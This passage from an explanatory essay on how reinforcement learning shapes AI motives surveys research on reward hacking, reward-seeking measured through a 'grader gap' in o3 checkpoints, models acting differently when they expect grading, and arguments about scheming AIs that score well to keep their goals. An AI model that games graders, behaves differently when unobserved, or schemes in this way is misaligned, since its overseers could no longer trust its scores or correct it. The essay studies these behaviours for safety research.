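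If the motives start exactly level, chance decides between them. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so whichever motive happens to produce more early successes gains an advantage. Larger batches and smaller steps make this less likely. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and GRPO used those ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used one of two rating instructions. Runs with the same instruction differed only in their seed, but the runs ended up with noticeably different personas. The model always identified itself as Qwen before training, and afterwards its identities ranged from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and ordinary training should vary less, because a model that sets its own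 reward can reinforce almost any accident.

When the bad behavior earns more reward, a good start may only delay the bad outcome. In Geodesic's example, an agent can solve 80% of tasks honestly, while cheating always works. Suppose 9% of its attempts are honest at first, 1% are cheating and 90% are useless. Training then pushes honest attempts up about seven times as strongly as cheating. But once the agent is honest 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, the average reward is 0.802, and only cheating earns more than that. From that point, more training makes cheating more common, and training with exact gradients eventually produces an agent that always cheats.

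Geodesic says these models are meant to build intuition and don't prove that language models behave the same way. These models have one task and a separate logit for every option, whereas a network's options share weights. Some experimental support comes from Barzdukas and colleagues. Geodesic reports that they used SFT to build language models with a known mixture of motives and then saw reinforcement learning change the mixture in a similar way.

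### More kinds of task

Training on many tasks could favour general motives over specific habits. *Physics of RL*, a post that develops this argument mathematically, asks when a model should learn to reason about its reward and when it should simply learn what works in each environment. For one environment, it writes the expected reward as

$$p\,S+(1-p)\,H$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model reasons about the reward, $S$ is its expected reward when it does, and $H$ is its expected reward when it relies on local habits. Gradient ascent raises the log-odds of $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)(S-H)$ and improves the local habits in proportion to $(1-p)H(1-H)$.

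Let $p$ be 0.1%, $S$ be 0.7 and $H$ be 0.3. The two pushes are about 0.0004 and 0.21, so the local habits improve about 500 times faster. They catch up with $S$ before reasoning about reward becomes common, and reasoning about reward loses its advantage. Now suppose there are 1,000 environments, that habits learned in one are useless in the others, and that reasoning about reward carries over completely. Every environment pushes on the same $p$, for a total push of 0.4, while the push on each set of habits is still 0.21. Reasoning about reward can now become common before the habits catch up. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and in the post's simulations a plot of the number of environments needed against the starting rarity is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

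The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about transfer. Skills such as arithmetic and debugging also carry over between tasks, without any reasoning about the grader, and would weaken the effect. The model also allows only two kinds of response and assumes that local habits don't make reasoning about reward more effective. Its scaling law is therefore a hypothesis to test in language models, and doesn't establish how many environments would be cause for concern.

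Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further towards measuring how traits spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits a change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that produced it, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. This helps because the remedy depends on the cause. If a trait spreads because it earns more reward, developers can change the grader, but if it spreads from one environment to another through shared weights, a better grader in the second environment may not be enough.

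### Does a model act on what it thinks the grader wants?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to measure reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains a stray block of text about a grader that rewards even ones. The model, a late checkpoint from training focused on capabilities, reasons about this and answers 4.

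Such prompts are an unreliable test because models may distrust what they read there. The researchers instead changed the beliefs by fine-tuning on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority wants the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Let $r_1$ be how often the first copy uses the style it believes graders reward, and $r_2$ how often the second copy uses that same style. The measure is

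$$\text{grader gap}=r_1-r_2$$

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model with only a general tendency to use the style would use it equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that follows the other authority would have a negative gap. The design also addresses the possibility that a model taught only that graders like a style will infer that users like it too, and use it to please them.

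They applied this to checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The other authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation. The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small and fairly flat. In two tests of honesty, one of which required breaking a promise to finish a task, the early checkpoint's behaviour depended little on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily. A good score from the late checkpoint would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects no grading.

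The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in grading. On one coding style, that version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Three other versions were trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, each showed the largest gaps in favour of the authority it was trained to please.

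The original gpt-oss-120b has a gap of 33 points, so the measure isn't zero for an ordinary model, and changes between checkpoints are more informative than any single value. All the o3 checkpoints come from one run, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. The late checkpoints may also have learned more readily from documents about graders because they had far more experience of being graded. The flat gaps for other authorities rule out a general increase in obedience, but they don't rule out this effect of grading experience.

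*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The two results could both be right, since Olmo and o3 differ in their starting models and their training. So far, the growth in reward-seeking is a finding about one run and has not been shown to hold for reinforcement learning in general.

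### Checkable answers and preference rewards

Most of this evidence, including Soubki and colleagues' work on arithmetic and the Olmo replication, comes from rewards for checkable answers. The o3 run was aimed at capabilities, and the toy models assume fixed rewards. Beam is a partial exception because its reward had components for different principles of behaviour.

The Price equation holds for any reward, because reward affects the trait only through the change in probabilities. When answers can be checked, a trait such as the use of lists spreads if correct answers happen to contain lists. With a preference reward, it can also spread because the reward model overrates the lists themselves, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models apparently did. The covariance could be the same in both cases, but a developer could distinguish them by rewriting the same answer with and without a list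 and seeing whether the reward changes.

Preference rewards may also offer less protection against motives such as seeking approval. A reward model trained on people's choices may give high scores to flattery, which has no effect on a program that checks a sum. This is an inference from how the two rewards work. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' measurements on checkpoints from preference training would test it.

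### Counting the motives that fit

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines an argument that schemers are likely because many kinds are possible. An agent needs a fairly specific motive to do well in training for the intended reason, but almost any long-term goal could lead a capable agent to scheme, that is, to score well in order to keep its goal and gain influence later. On this argument, far more schemers than well-motivated agents fit the training data, so training should find a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith puts more weight on the looser claim that the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is some reason for training to avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for agents that are capable of it and trained by standard methods.

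Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't learn. Take a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and must answer 20 new yes-or-no questions. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to answer them, and only 211 get at least 18 right. If each were equally likely, the classifier would almost certainly do worse than that. Yet trained networks often do well on such questions, so training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data.

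Defenders of the argument can answer that one should count settings of the network's weights, or count simpler solutions more heavily, instead of counting every possible set of answers equally. That is a better method, and close to how Teney and colleagues define underspecification, but it makes the argument depend on how likely training is to find each solution. If there are 1,000 bad motives for every good one, and training is 10,000 times less likely to find any particular bad one, the odds are still ten to one in favour of the good motive. The number of motives alone gives no reason to expect any particular ratio between those likelihoods.

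In Geodesic's model, a group of motives may not benefit from its combined probability. Suppose one good motive starts at 2% and forty bad ones start at 0.2% each, or 8% in total. All of them earn full reward, and everything else fails. With exact gradients, when the success rate reaches 90%, the good motive has 38% and the bad ones together have 52%. At 99% success, the good motive leads by 65% to 34%, because each bad motive gets only a small update of its own.

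That result reverses if the bad motives share the same underlying computation. Forty schemers with different goals might all rely on the same reasoning about why to score well in training, and every success would strengthen that reasoning for all of them. If they grow together as one pattern that starts at 8%, they end at about 98%. Whether to count them as forty motives or as one depends on how the network represents them, and we can't learn that by listing possible goals.

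Belrose and Pope's reply is limited because the dispute concerns situations unlike the training data, and networks' success on new examples that resemble that data doesn't settle it. In the coin game, a network that had learned its levels well still pursued the wrong thing when the coin moved. Its success in training was no evidence that it sought the coin, because both policies would have succeeded equally well. Counting solutions can establish this, but to learn which solution is likely, researchers have to vary the training and see what the network learns, as Baines and colleagues did in their charter experiments.
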